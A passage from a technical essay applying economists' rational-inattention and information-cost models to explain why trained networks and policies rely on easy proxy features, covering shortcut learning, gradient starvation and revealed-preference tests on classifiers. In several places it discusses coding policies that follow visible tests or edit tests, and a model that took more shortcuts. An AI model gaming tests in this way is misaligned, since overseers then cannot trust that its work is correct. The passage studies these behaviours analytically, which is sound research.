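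An observer can also misjudge what a learner values when some options are easier to study than others. Walker-Jones considers an investor choosing between a local and a foreign business with identical prospects, where the local one is easier to study. Because the local business's quality is easier to notice, the investor tends to choose it if both are good and the foreign one if both are bad. An economist who fitted an ordinary logit model to these choices would wrongly conclude that good local businesses are worth more than good foreign ones, and that bad local businesses are worth less than bad foreign ones.

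Assigning each feature its own cost can therefore represent a preference for the easier feature. But the modeler has to specify both the features and their costs. The formula allows parity to cost twenty times as much as a single bit, or half as much, so it is not evidence for either.

### Prices for telling situations apart

Another approach derives the difficulty of a feature from the situations it separates. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, start from the idea that information has a constant marginal cost, so that surveying 100 customers costs ten times as much as surveying 10. They prove that this principle, with some technical conditions, leads to the cost

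C = Σ βᵢⱼ D(Pᵢ ‖ Pⱼ)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of situations i and j. Pᵢ gives the probability of each signal in situation i, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly the signals favor i over j on average when i is true. The coefficient βᵢⱼ sets how much each unit of that evidence adds to the total cost. For a doctor, β might be high for telling two viral infections apart and lower for telling a viral infection from a bacterial one.

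For situations that differ along a single scale, Pomatto and colleagues derive a cost per unit of evidence of κ/(i − j)², where i and j are the positions of the two situations on the scale and κ is a constant. Evidence that separates 49 red balls from 51 therefore costs 100 times as much per unit as evidence that separates 40 from 60. Predicted accuracy rises smoothly as the number of red balls moves away from 50, as it does in Dean and Neligh's experiment.

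The two costs also grow differently with repeated evidence. Suppose a coin favors one side 80% of the time and the learner doesn't know which. One toss provides 0.193 nats about the favored side. Under mutual information, a million tosses cost at most 0.693 nats, 3.6 times as much as one. Under Pomatto and colleagues' formula, they cost a million times as much as one, and certainty has infinite cost.

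The economists explain that their cost applies to producing information, such as reporting a newspaper story, while Sims's applies to absorbing it, such as reading the story. A policy that judges a program already has the full text but still has to work out whether the program is correct, which seems closer to reporting than to reading.

Hébert and Woodford's *neighborhood-based* cost is related. It groups situations into overlapping neighborhoods X₁, X₂ and so on, and charges separately for the information that distinguishes situations within each one:

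C = Σ κᵢ P(Xᵢ) I(y; x | x in Xᵢ)

Dean and Neligh fitted a version of the neighborhood model with one neighborhood containing every count and a small one for each pair of adjacent counts. They compared models by the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models. On the distance experiment, the neighborhood model scored 313, compared with 479 for the Shannon model.

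This approach can assign parity a high cost without treating it as a special case. Suppose each neighborhood is a pair of twenty-bit inputs that differ in exactly one bit, and all pairs have the same κ. Learning the parity then costs exactly 20 times as much as learning one chosen bit, because the parity differs between an input and all twenty of its neighbors, while the chosen bit differs for only one of them. Similarly, any one-character edit to a correct program that makes a valid visible test fail also makes the program incorrect, but many edits make it incorrect without failing a visible test. Correctness therefore changes at least as often as the test result between a correct program and its neighbors.

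However, the answer depends heavily on how the modeler measures similarity. If we instead apply Pomatto and colleagues' inverse-square rule to every pair of inputs, and define distance as the number of bits in which they differ, a report of the parity costs only 1.14 times as much as an equally reliable report of the single bit. This is because most pairs differ in about ten bits, and together these distant pairs add far more to the cost than neighboring pairs do. Both versions assume that similar inputs are harder to tell apart, but only the earlier version makes parity much harder to learn.

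Similarity also misses part of what makes a feature hard to compute. If coin tosses set the labels of the million or so possible inputs, about ten of an input's twenty neighbors would have the opposite label. The neighborhood cost would be about half as high for this random label as for parity. Yet a short program can compute parity, while the random label requires a table of all the answers.

### Changing the measure of information

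Some economists replace the information measure. A simple version raises mutual information to a power, so the cost is λI^σ. When σ is above 1, each additional nat costs more than the last, and accuracy responds less to higher stakes. In Dean and Neligh's experiment on incentives, the best estimate of σ was 4.23. With that estimate, predicted accuracy rises from about 67% to 74%, close to what people achieved.

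Raising the amount of information to a power doesn't help with difficulty, because two equal amounts remain equal when raised to the same power. *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* (Csaba, 2021) generalizes mutual information in a different way to allow a more flexible response to incentives, but its cost is also invariant under compression. Pomatto and colleagues point out that any convex cost unaffected by relabeling the situations predicts equal accuracy on easy and hard screens. A measure that reflects difficulty has to treat some situations as more alike than others.

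Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, give a general form that includes measures of both kinds:

I_f = min over m of Σ m(s) f(P₁(s)/m(s), …, Pₙ(s)/m(s))

Here Pᵢ(s) is the probability of signal s in situation i, and m is the single distribution of signals that best represents all the situations together. The convex function f penalizes departures from m. The penalty is zero when each signal has the same probability in every situation, so the signals carry no information. One choice of f gives mutual information.

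Another choice gives what Bloedel and colleagues call nested Shannon entropy. The modeler groups situations with similar attributes, and the learner first finds out which group it faces and then which member of that group. Separating two members of a group can then have a higher cost than separating two groups. This is more realistic than Shannon's cost, but the modeler still chooses the groups, as with the neighborhoods.

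### Usable information

Computer scientists have approached the problem from the other side, by asking how much information a limited learner can get out of an input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of allowed prediction models. For an input x and a label z, the usable information, or *V-information*, is

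I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x)

H_V(z | x) is the lowest average error, measured as log loss, that any model in V achieves when predicting z from x. H_V(z) is the lowest that any model in V achieves without x. If V contains every possible model, the difference H_V(z) − H_V(z | x) is ordinary mutual information.

Encryption shows why the restriction matters. In some systems, an encrypted message and the public key together determine the original text, so the text counts as fully known when measured by mutual information, even though someone who can't break the cipher learns none of it. Processing such as decryption can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information.

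The definition distinguishes the parity from the single bit. If V contains only logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, the single bit provides 0.693 nats of usable information about its label. The twenty bits provide none about their parity, because no weighted sum of them predicts parity better than chance. If V also includes networks that can compute parity, the single bit and the twenty bits each provide 0.693 nats.

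V-information thus formalizes much of what Hermann and colleagues mean by availability, including its dependence on the learner. It may also help explain why GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts when it reasoned more in Helff and colleagues' test, since extra reasoning lets the model perform a wider range of computations.

Replacing mutual information with V-information in Sims's objective would be a mistake, though, because the features that are hardest to extract would then have zero cost. For a learner limited to logistic regression, for example, a response that tracked parity would carry no V-information from the input, so the objective would assign it no cost.

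Usable information works better as a limit on which responses are possible. One could rank sets of models by the computation they need, assign each set a cost, and let the learner choose among them. In the coding example, a small set might contain only models that read the test result, while a larger one might also contain models that analyze the program perfectly. With stakes of 1 and a 95% accurate proxy, the larger set adds 0.05 to expected reward, so the learner would choose it only if its added cost were below 0.05. V-information does not specify this cost of computation. Another way to set it is by the length of the program the learner uses.

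The definition also assumes that the learner finds the best model in V. A network may be large enough to compute parity and still not learn it in training. Experiments with parity features can measure this gap. If V contains everything the network could represent, it will overstate what the trained policy can use, but limiting V to what the policy turned out to use makes the explanation circular, because V is then defined by the behavior it is meant to explain.

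### How much freedom is too much?

Every change that makes the cost function more realistic gives the modeler more choices to make. Pomatto and colleagues' general formula has 380 coefficients for twenty situations, and over a trillion for all inputs of twenty bits. Dean and Neligh observe that an unrestricted cost function is in effect a free parameter with very many dimensions. Bloedel and colleagues note that costs are also rarely observable, which makes assumptions about them hard to test.

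Even with no restrictions on the cost function, the theory requires that a person's accuracy not fall as the prize rises. In the incentive experiment, 81% of participants showed no significant violation of this requirement or the theory's other basic condition. But a modeler could fit nearly any preference a trained policy shows between two features by choosing both features' costs after observing that preference.

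Estimates from people suggest that a cost fitted to one task may not carry over well to another. Dean and Neligh's estimate of λ was $28.82 per nat when people distinguished 49 balls from 51, and $7.38 when the counts varied more widely. We would expect this difference if λ partly reflected the difficulty of the task. A model with both neighborhoods and a power fitted the two experiments together far better than Shannon's, scoring 647 against 1,681 (lower is better). But its estimate of σ was 4.23 from the incentive experiment alone and 0.94 from the distance experiment alone. Part of that gap may be due to the design, because the distance experiment used a single prize and so gave little evidence about how people respond to incentives.

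Separate cost parameters for the proxy and the intended feature seem the best compromise for a trained policy. They add only one parameter to Sims's model, and both can be estimated from data. Walker-Jones (2025), in *Foundation and identification of multi-attribute Shannon entropy*, gives conditions under which a researcher can recover the whole cost function from choices between pairs of options. A researcher could estimate the two parameters at one level of proxy reliability and then predict behavior at another. With λ_a = 0.10 and λ_b = 0.35, for example, the learner should catch 63% of the proxy's errors when the proxy is right 95% of the time and 86% when it is right 80% of the time. If both parameters were 0.35, it would catch 95% at either level of reliability.

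## Do trained networks pass the economists' tests for costly learning?

An image classifier has passed the economists' test for costly learning, but only narrowly, and the test did not involve a choice between an easy feature and a hard one. The test checks whether any cost function could account for a network's behavior, so researchers don't have to choose one in advance. Economists call this approach *revealed preference* because it infers what someone valued from what they chose.

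### Testing for a cost without knowing it

A researcher trains the same kind of network several times, using a different loss function each time. A *loss function* sets the penalty for each combination of prediction and correct answer, and training reduces the average penalty, much as reinforcement learning increases reward. For each correct answer, the researcher then counts how often each version of the network makes each prediction. The test requires no other information about the network.

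The data must meet two conditions. One is that the network could not lower its loss by replacing every instance of one prediction with another. Suppose 30% of the X-rays that a network calls healthy show pneumonia, and that a missed case has a penalty of 3 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. Calling these X-rays healthy gives an average loss of 0.9, while calling them all pneumonia would give 0.7. The network violates the condition because it could have done better without learning anything more. The change has to cover every X-ray with the same prediction because the researcher cannot tell whether the network could have told them apart.

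The other condition concerns what the network learned. Caplin, Martin and Marx illustrate it with two loss functions, here called A and B. The table shows the average loss for each combination of loss function and learning, after the predictions are adjusted to suit that loss function.

| | What the network learned under A | What the network learned under B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function A | 1 | 0 |
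| Loss function B | 1 | 0.5 |

Under loss function A, the network's loss would have been 0 instead of 1 if it had learned what it learned under B. This rules out a fixed capacity as its only limit, because the network was evidently able to learn this, and a learner limited only by capacity would have learned it under A too.

A cost of learning might explain why the network did not choose the learning under B both times, but only if that learning cost at least 1 more than the learning under A. Under loss function B, the network did choose it, although it lowered the loss by only 0.5. That makes sense only if the extra cost was at most 0.5. These two requirements contradict each other, so costly learning cannot explain these numbers either.

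Swapping what the network learned under the two loss functions shows the contradiction more quickly. The swap lowers the total loss from 1.5 to 1 but leaves the total cost of learning unchanged, because each kind of learning still occurs once. With three or more loss functions, the researcher also checks longer cycles, in which A takes what the network learned under B, B takes what it learned under C, and C takes what it learned under A. Caplin and Dean proved in 2015 that some cost function fits the data if no cycle and no wholesale change of predictions lowers the total loss.

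When the condition holds, the same reasoning gives a range for the cost. If the learning under A had produced a loss of 1.75 under loss function B, the learning under B would have reduced that loss by 1.25. Any extra cost between 1 and 1.25 would then explain both choices.

### The pneumonia classifier

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, applied these conditions to CheXNeXt, a neural network that detects disease in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 X-rays, of which 1.27% had a pneumonia label. For each X-ray the network gives a score a between 0 and 1, and the loss is

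−β log(a) if the X-ray shows pneumonia

−(1 − β) log(1 − a) if it does not

The class weight β sets how much a missed case matters compared with a false alarm. Caplin and colleagues trained the network about 400 times at each of three weights, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of random differences between runs. The highest weight is close to the one CheXNeXt's developers used in an earlier version. Pneumonia is rare, so without a high weight a network could score well by calling almost everyone healthy.

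The network met the condition on predictions. Under this loss, the best score is the probability you get after multiplying the odds of pneumonia by β/(1 − β). With a weight of β = 0.99, an X-ray with a 1.27% chance of showing pneumonia should get a score of 56%, which would badly mislead a doctor who read it as a probability. When Caplin and colleagues sorted the X-rays into ten groups by score, the pneumonia rate in each group was close to the rate the formula implies.

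Large networks are often overconfident, which would violate this condition. Caplin and colleagues' model was not overconfident, and they think averaging over many runs likely explains why. A single network, which is what people usually deploy as a trained policy, might not give the same result.

Because the scores fit the formula, the researchers could convert them back into probabilities and calculate how each version would have done under the other weights. The table gives the average losses, multiplied by 100.

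| Weight used to calculate the loss | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The version trained with a weight of 0.7 has the lowest loss in every row. Even a hospital that cares 99 times as much about a missed case as about a false alarm would get a lower loss by training with a weight of 0.7 and adjusting the scores afterward. This contradicts fixed-capacity learning, which Caplin and colleagues rejected with p = 0.001 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

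The differences are small. At a weight of 0.99, using what the network learned at 0.7 would lower the loss by about 0.4%. A fairer baseline is a network that ignores the X-rays and gives everyone the same score, which would have a loss of about 1.54 in the table's units. Against that baseline, training at 0.99 gave up about 3% of the benefit of looking at the X-rays. People departed further from fixed capacity in the ball-judging data that Caplin and colleagues reanalyzed, where the corresponding gain at the lowest prize was about 12%.

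### How narrowly the network passed

The cycle condition came close to failing. If the versions trained with 0.7 and 0.9 swapped what they had learned, the loss at 0.7 would rise by 0.00002548 and the loss at 0.9 would fall by 0.00002529. The total would rise by 0.00000019, about five millionths of either loss, so the condition holds. The margin is so small that the condition appears to fail when checked with the rounded figures in the table. Every other cycle would raise the total loss by at least 0.00005.

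Caplin and colleagues therefore could not reject costly learning at any level of significance. They also drew 10,000 bootstrap samples, new data sets picked at random from the original predictions, and only 53% met the condition exactly. That is about what we would expect if the true margin were zero. The data are compatible with costly learning, but almost equally compatible with a slight violation of it. The samples reuse the same trained networks, so the 53% does not reflect how much the result might change if the networks were retrained.

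The cycle condition holds only for the matching of the three versions to the three loss functions that has the lowest total loss, so unless there is a tie, just one of the six possible matchings can satisfy it. Caplin and colleagues argue that the test was demanding because the condition would have failed under any other matching, but this is true of any data that pass without a tie. A network whose learning had nothing to do with its loss function would still pass about one time in six. The matching that exchanges 0.7 and 0.9 fails by only 0.00000019, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

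### What the inferred costs mean

In *Modeling Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the study, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) also worked out which pseudo-costs would fit the data. Only differences in cost affect the network's choices, so they assigned zero cost to what the network learned at a weight of 0.99. The ranges below follow from their estimates.

| Weight used in training | Pseudo-cost (in units of 0.00001) |
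|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.0 to 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 to 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 0 |

The difference in cost between 0.7 and 0.9 has a much narrower range, from 2.529 to 2.548. The width of this range is exactly the margin by which the cycle condition held, and if that margin had been negative, no cost would have fitted the data. The paper describes the relationship between the two costs as nearly pinned down by the data, but this apparent precision is another sign of how close the network came to failing.

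The network behaves as if it learned more, at a higher learning cost, when the weight on pneumonia was low. Caplin and colleagues find this sensible because a low weight on pneumonia means a high weight on healthy X-rays, which are far more common. They suggest that the training code may produce this behavior by using the loss to decide how long to train or when to take smaller steps. They also connect their result to research on *implicit regularization*, the idea that training often favors simpler models as if the loss included a penalty for complexity.

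Another possible explanation is that the network learns less at a weight of 0.99 because it has fewer effective examples. At that weight, the 1.27% of X-rays with pneumonia, about 1,400 images, carry 56% of the total weight in the loss, compared with 3% at a weight of 0.7. The inferred cost would look the same under either explanation. Comparing that cost with running time, energy use or the number of passes through the data would help to show what it measures, and Caplin and colleagues propose this comparison as future work.

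The result also depends on the scale of the loss functions. The network was trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant should leave the trained network almost unchanged, but it can change the test result. Multiplying the loss at 0.9 by 1.01 would make the swap between 0.7 and 0.9 lower the total loss, and the network would fail. If we rescaled the two loss functions so that the average X-ray had the same weight in both, the saving at 0.9 would be almost three times the extra loss at 0.7. A rationally inattentive learner would learn more when the stakes rose, while this network would probably learn the same amount. The network therefore passes partly because of a convention about how to write the weights.

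### Shannon's cost does not fit the classifier

Passing the cycle condition means that some cost function fits, but not necessarily Sims's. Caplin and colleagues leave specific cost functions to future work and note that Shannon entropy would give especially strong predictions. One such prediction already disagrees with their data.

Suppose the learner can choose any signal about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia and pays λ per nat. Let γ be its belief that the X-ray shows pneumonia. We can plot the expected loss minus λH(γ) against γ and solve the problem with a straight line, as in the example of the two fixes, except that the line now touches the curve from below because the learner is minimizing. The curvature is

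[λ − β(1 − β)/s] / [γ(1 − γ)], where s = βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ)

For a weight above one half, s increases with γ, so the curvature changes sign at most once, from negative to positive. A straight line can then touch the curve from below at most two points, and if there are two, one is at γ = 0. A learner with Shannon's cost would therefore either give every X-ray the same score or sort the X-rays into two groups, and it would be certain that one of those groups contained no pneumonia.

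The real network gave a wide range of scores, and the pneumonia rate rose steadily with them. Shannon's cost could still roughly indicate how much the network learns, but it does not describe what it learns. The same problem might arise with a policy that reported its confidence, since it would probably show many more than the two beliefs the theory allows in the two-fix example.

### Tests that also infer what the network values

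An advantage of the pneumonia study is that the researchers knew the loss function and could change it. An earlier paper, *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021), inferred both the cost of learning and the *utility*, meaning the value a network assigns to each correct or incorrect answer. It studied 200 networks of five well-known designs, which sorted small color images into ten classes such as ships, trucks and cats. Each test compared 20 networks of the same design, trained for between 10 and 200 passes through the data. All five designs met both conditions, by what the paper describes as a large margin.

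Leaving utility unobserved makes these conditions much easier to meet. Suppose one network is right 60% of the time and another 90%, because the second trained for longer. A researcher can assign a correct answer a utility of 1 for the weaker network and 2 for the stronger one. Swapping what they learned would raise the weaker network's expected utility by 0.3 and lower the stronger one's by 0.6, so the cycle condition holds. The researcher would conclude that the stronger network gained more utility from being right, although the two differed only in training time. The earlier example with loss functions A and B also meets the conditions if every penalty in B is doubled.

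Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that any data pass trivially if every answer has zero utility and learning has zero cost, and that a single network passes whatever it does. They therefore measured how far the data were from failing. When they required all 20 networks to share one utility function, the average margin fell to about a twentieth of its previous size. Requiring a shared utility function matches the experiment more closely, because the networks trained for different lengths of time but were rewarded for the same things.

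The inferred utilities do not seem to describe a stable property of the networks. For the VGG16 design, the simplest utility function that fitted the data assigned a correctly classified truck more than 100 times the utility of a correctly classified ship. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy present this as the network's order of priorities. But when they halved the step size every 30 passes instead of every 20, the same method gave ships 12 times the utility of trucks. The data set has equal numbers of both, so neither ordering reflects how common the classes are.

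They also trained networks on images with 11 levels of added noise and used the economic model to predict how accurate a network would be at levels in between. The largest error for any class of image was 5.9 percentage points. This is better evidence than a good fit, because the predictions could have been wrong. However, averaging the accuracies at the two nearest noise levels might work as well, and without that comparison we cannot tell how much the economic model contributed.

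### Extensions to language models

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, extended the method to a language model that rated text on a six-level scale of hate speech. They report that the model behaves as a rationally inattentive decision-maker, with the highest utility for recognizing the most toxic text. Their example used 200 pairs of true and assigned ratings, an average of fewer than six for each of the 36 possible combinations. They again inferred the utility from the behavior it was meant to explain, so the result adds little to the evidence from image classifiers.

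Part of their motivation is a resemblance between rational inattention and the attention mechanism in language models, which weights some parts of a text more than others. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) connects this mechanism mathematically to Matějka and McKay's choice formula. Both the mechanism and the formula convert scores into shares by taking exponentials and dividing each by their total. But this is a common way to turn scores into probabilities, and it doesn't imply that a model gathers information only when the benefit exceeds a cost.

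*Artificial Effort* (2026) gave language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found that promising money in the prompt had no detectable effect on accuracy. This isn't evidence against costly learning, because a model has no obvious use for money. But it does suggest that to test a language model, researchers would have to vary the stakes in the reward used for training, as Caplin and colleagues did with the loss function. That takes far more computing than changing a prompt. Their experiment took about 1,800 hours on graphics processors for a network much smaller than a current language model.

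### What a pass would say about proxies

A policy can pass the economists' tests even if information costs are not why it relies on a proxy. For example, a policy that always follows the visible tests learns the same thing under every reward, so swapping what it learned between rewards changes nothing and it satisfies the cycle condition. It also satisfies the condition on predictions, as long as the visible tests are right more often than not. This would be true even if the policy followed the visible tests only because it never tried the other fix in training. The policy would also pass the test for fixed capacity, which the pneumonia classifier failed.

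The tests also don't measure which features a network uses, only how often each prediction occurs with each correct answer. A network that recognized pneumonia from the lungs could get the same test results as one that relied on a mark common on sicker patients' X-rays. Varying the loss function, as Caplin and colleagues did, or the training time, as Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy did, does not reveal which kind of feature a network uses.

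The economists' tests are even harder to apply to a policy. A classifier's data include the correct answer for every image, so a researcher can calculate the loss from predictions that the network never made. A policy receives a reward only for the responses it tries, and those responses affect what it learns next. In coding tasks, a researcher could still run the verifier on alternative responses after training. They would first need to sort the responses into a few types, such as honest solutions and edits to the tests, because a language model rarely gives the same response twice.

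Even if a policy clearly passed these tests, the result would not show whether correctness was harder for it to learn about than test results. To find out whether a network favors a feature because the feature is easy to extract, an experimenter has to vary that ease directly while keeping the feature's reliability fixed.

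## How do networks trade reliability against ease of extraction?

Networks will use a feature that is easier to extract even when it is somewhat less reliable, both in classification and in reinforcement learning. It is less clear that they do so because the added reliability isn't worth the extra processing. Gradient descent could produce much the same behavior without weighing the two.

### Varying reliability and ease separately

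Hermann and colleagues introduced a way to vary predictivity and availability independently. Each of their synthetic examples contains two hidden numbers, a *core* feature and a *shortcut*, which correspond to the intended feature and the proxy. They multiply each number by its own fixed pattern of 100 values and add the results, so the network receives 100 values and has to recover the features from them. To make the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity, they scale up the values in its pattern.

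After training, they test the network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, many of which point to different classes. Their measure of reliance on the shortcut amounts to

reliance = 2 × (share of answers matching the shortcut − share matching the core feature)

A network's reliance on the shortcut is 1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core feature. Some reliance can be sensible because the shortcut adds evidence, so *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically best classifier for the same data.

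In the main example, the core feature was right 90% of the time, the shortcut was right 85% of the time, and the shortcut's pattern was 64 times as large. The network's shortcut bias was 0.53. We can calculate from the design that the best classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so the network's reliance was about −0.14. The network used the two features almost equally when it should have relied much more on the core one.

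This mistake reduces accuracy very little. If the network separated the classes with a straight line, it would be right about 90.2% of the time with a reliance of −0.14, compared with 90.7% for the best classifier. Even a very small information cost on the core feature could therefore explain a large bias.

The bias grew with the depth of the network and was much larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones, which were nearly unbiased. For a simplified two-layer network with nonlinear ReLU units, Hermann and colleagues proved that the network leans toward the feature with the larger product aμ. Here a is the size of the feature's pattern, and μ is the distance of each class's average from the boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network should therefore favor the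 less reliable feature once its pattern is about 1.24 times as large. A feature that is right only 60% of the time would need a pattern about five times as large as the 90% feature's. The theorem does not give the size of the bias.

Enlarging a pattern changes neither mutual information nor the usable information available to an unrestricted linear model. It doesn't make the feature simpler to compute either, because a network can offset a 64-fold enlargement by making one set of weights 64 times smaller. But the larger pattern produces larger gradients, so training picks it up sooner. It also needs smaller weights, which would matter if large weights were penalized.

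Hermann and colleagues also made features harder to compute by passing them through layers of a random network, and the trained networks again favored the feature that was easier to recover. Availability therefore includes both how quickly training finds a feature and how much computation the feature needs. Only the second resembles the effort a person makes when studying a hard question.

### Natural images

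Size has a similar effect in pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, on images of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the class. When both shapes were equally reliable, the classifier relied more on the larger one. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the classifier was biased toward the circle even if the circle was less reliable.

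The researchers then used Waterbirds, a set of images that places photographs of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds. The bird indicated the correct class in 99% of training images, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more reliable, the classifier made many more mistakes on images in which the bird and the background disagreed. The best possible classifier's error rate on those images would have changed far less. They found the same pattern when the classifier predicted whether people had labeled a face attractive and the proxy was whether the person was smiling.

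Hermann and colleagues tested whether the backgrounds were easier to extract by editing the images. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and turning the background gray each made classifiers better at recognizing birds on the wrong background. This is good evidence that availability affects which feature a network uses, although a larger bird may also be easier to recognize for other reasons, such as more visible detail.

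### Features that are hard to compute

Parity gives more control over difficulty. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) built data sets from strings of bits, using the parity of about half the bits as the feature. The network has to discover which bits count. There are 70 ways to choose half of 8 bits and 12,870 ways to choose half of 16, so longer strings make the feature less available. To lower its predictivity, Paren made the feature point to the wrong label in a chosen share of examples.

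Long parities are much harder for networks to learn than short ones, but mutual information does not capture this difference. A *multilayer perceptron*, a simple network of fully connected layers, reliably learned parities of strings up to 16 bits long from 8,000 training examples. It could learn parities of 22-bit strings with ten times as many examples.

Paren compared this network with a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The transformer handled noise better, while the perceptron tended to memorize examples with misleading features. But the transformer had more trouble with long strings, and additional data helped it less.

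One architecture did better on noisy features and the other on difficult ones. If each had a single information cost, the one with the lower cost should have done better on both. The cost would therefore have to depend on both the learner and the feature, which fits the definition of availability but leaves more costs to estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and the two networks used different learning rates and regularization.

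Paren also gave the networks two features at once. One had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time. The other varied from 6 to 12 bits and from 50% to 100% accuracy. Whenever the more reliable feature was wrong, the less reliable one was wrong too, so combining them could not improve on using the more reliable one alone. With small training sets, the networks often failed to use the more reliable feature. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use it in every combination tested. The transformer also trained for longer as its data set grew.

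The harder feature thus seems to become easier to extract as the training set grows. This would be odd if the difficulty arose at every decision, but natural if it came from learning the rule once.

The networks did worse when Paren combined five easy, weak features with one hard, perfect one. Each weak feature was right 60% of the time and had 2, 4 or 6 bits. The perfect one had 2 to 14 bits. With 8,000 examples, both networks reached about 99.9% accuracy in training, but they generally failed to use the perfect feature once it had 10 bits or more. When the weak features had only 2 bits, they didn't fail until the perfect feature had 14 bits.

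Costly information does not explain this result well. The five weak features split three to two in 58% of cases, and the majority is then right only 60% of the time. By the earlier threshold, a learner would ignore the perfect feature in those cases only if the information cost were at least 2.5 times the stakes. At that cost per nat, a learner would not have memorized the training labels either, because doing so takes just as much information. Yet the networks learned almost everything about their training labels without learning the rule.

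Supplying new examples in every batch, which rules out memorization, improved the perceptron's results but often made the transformer's worse. Paren attributes the transformer's decline to its strong bias toward simple functions, which makes it slow to learn anything when no simple feature predicts the label well.

### Fitting the easy feature first

The other explanation for these results is that gradient descent fits the easy feature first, and the remaining error may then be too small for the network to learn the harder one. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues named this *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They showed in a simplified network that common features slow the learning of rarer ones.

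The effect comes from the usual loss function for classification, cross-entropy. For each example, it changes the network's output in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the network gives the correct answer. Suppose the network has learned a proxy that is right 95% of the time and follows it with 95% confidence. The push toward the correct answer is 0.05 where the proxy is right and 0.95 where it is wrong. If the intended feature is always right, the average push toward using it is

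0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

At the start of training, when the network assigns both answers equal probability, this push is 0.5. Learning the proxy has therefore removed about four fifths of it. A 99% proxy would reduce the push to 0.02.

Gradient starvation and rational inattention both predict that a more reliable proxy discourages learning about the intended feature. But gradient starvation has no threshold at which learning stops. As long as the proxy makes some errors, training still pushes the network somewhat toward the intended feature, and with enough training the network may come to use it.

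Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of this effect for very wide networks with two interacting features. Strengthening the stronger feature reduced the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also gave an example with two classes of points in a plane. When a small shift made the classes separable by a straight line, the network relied on horizontal position alone. Longer training and several standard forms of regularization did not change this.

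They then tested a remedy, *spectral decoupling*, which penalizes large outputs. A network that cannot become very confident keeps some error on every example, so it can still learn from other features. They trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-performing group, blond men, from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

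A rational inattention model would not predict this improvement. Penalizing confident answers lowers the value of any information the network acquires, so a rationally inattentive learner would have less reason to study the harder feature. The experiment used a more flexible version of the penalty with four settings to tune, which may account for some of the gain.

Another of their experiments is weaker evidence. The network had to sort handwritten digits into low and high, and the digits' colors usually matched the labels in training but mostly indicated the wrong label in the test. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 24% to 68%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, while color predicted at least 80% in training. Favoring color, as the original network did, was the better strategy on the training data. The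 researchers also used the test data to choose the penalty's settings.

### Why easy features can stay dominant

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study the speed of learning with the *neural tangent kernel*, a mathematical description of how changing a network's parameters for one example affects its outputs on others. In a very wide network, this kernel stays nearly constant during training. It divides what the network has to learn into separate components, and with a squared-error loss the remaining error in component i after time t is proportional to

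e^(−ηkᵢt)

Here η is the learning rate and kᵢ, the component's eigenvalue, measures how quickly the network learns that component. If one component has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the first has 1% of its error left when the second has 63%. Lim and colleagues showed that in linear networks, features shared by larger groups of training examples have larger eigenvalues. A proxy present in most of the data is therefore faster to learn.

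They also found that such a feature can stay dominant after training has finished. Suppose the groups' average inputs point in unrelated directions and each has length 1. The final weight on a group's feature is π/(s + π), where π is the group's share of the data and s is the variance within groups. If one group makes up 45% of the data and another 5%, the larger group's feature gets about 5.2 times the weight when the variance is 0.5, but only 1.2 times when it is 0.01. This imbalance comes from the best linear fit to varied data and doesn't require an information cost or an early lead in training.

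Lim and colleagues proved that as the spectral decoupling penalty grows, a linear network approaches the same balance of features that it would reach with squared error. That balance can still favor the majority feature, so preventing overconfidence does not remove every cause of proxy reliance.

Lim and colleagues extended the analysis to real photographs by measuring how closely a label matches the components with the largest eigenvalues. In both Waterbirds and the hair-color task, the shortcut label scored higher than the correct label. However, they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting a trained network's predictions, so this comparison is partly circular. A more direct test used digits with a patch in the corner as the shortcut. Enlarging the patch from one pixel to 7 × 7 pixels raised the shortcut's score, as the theory predicts.

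### Policies that pursue the wrong goal

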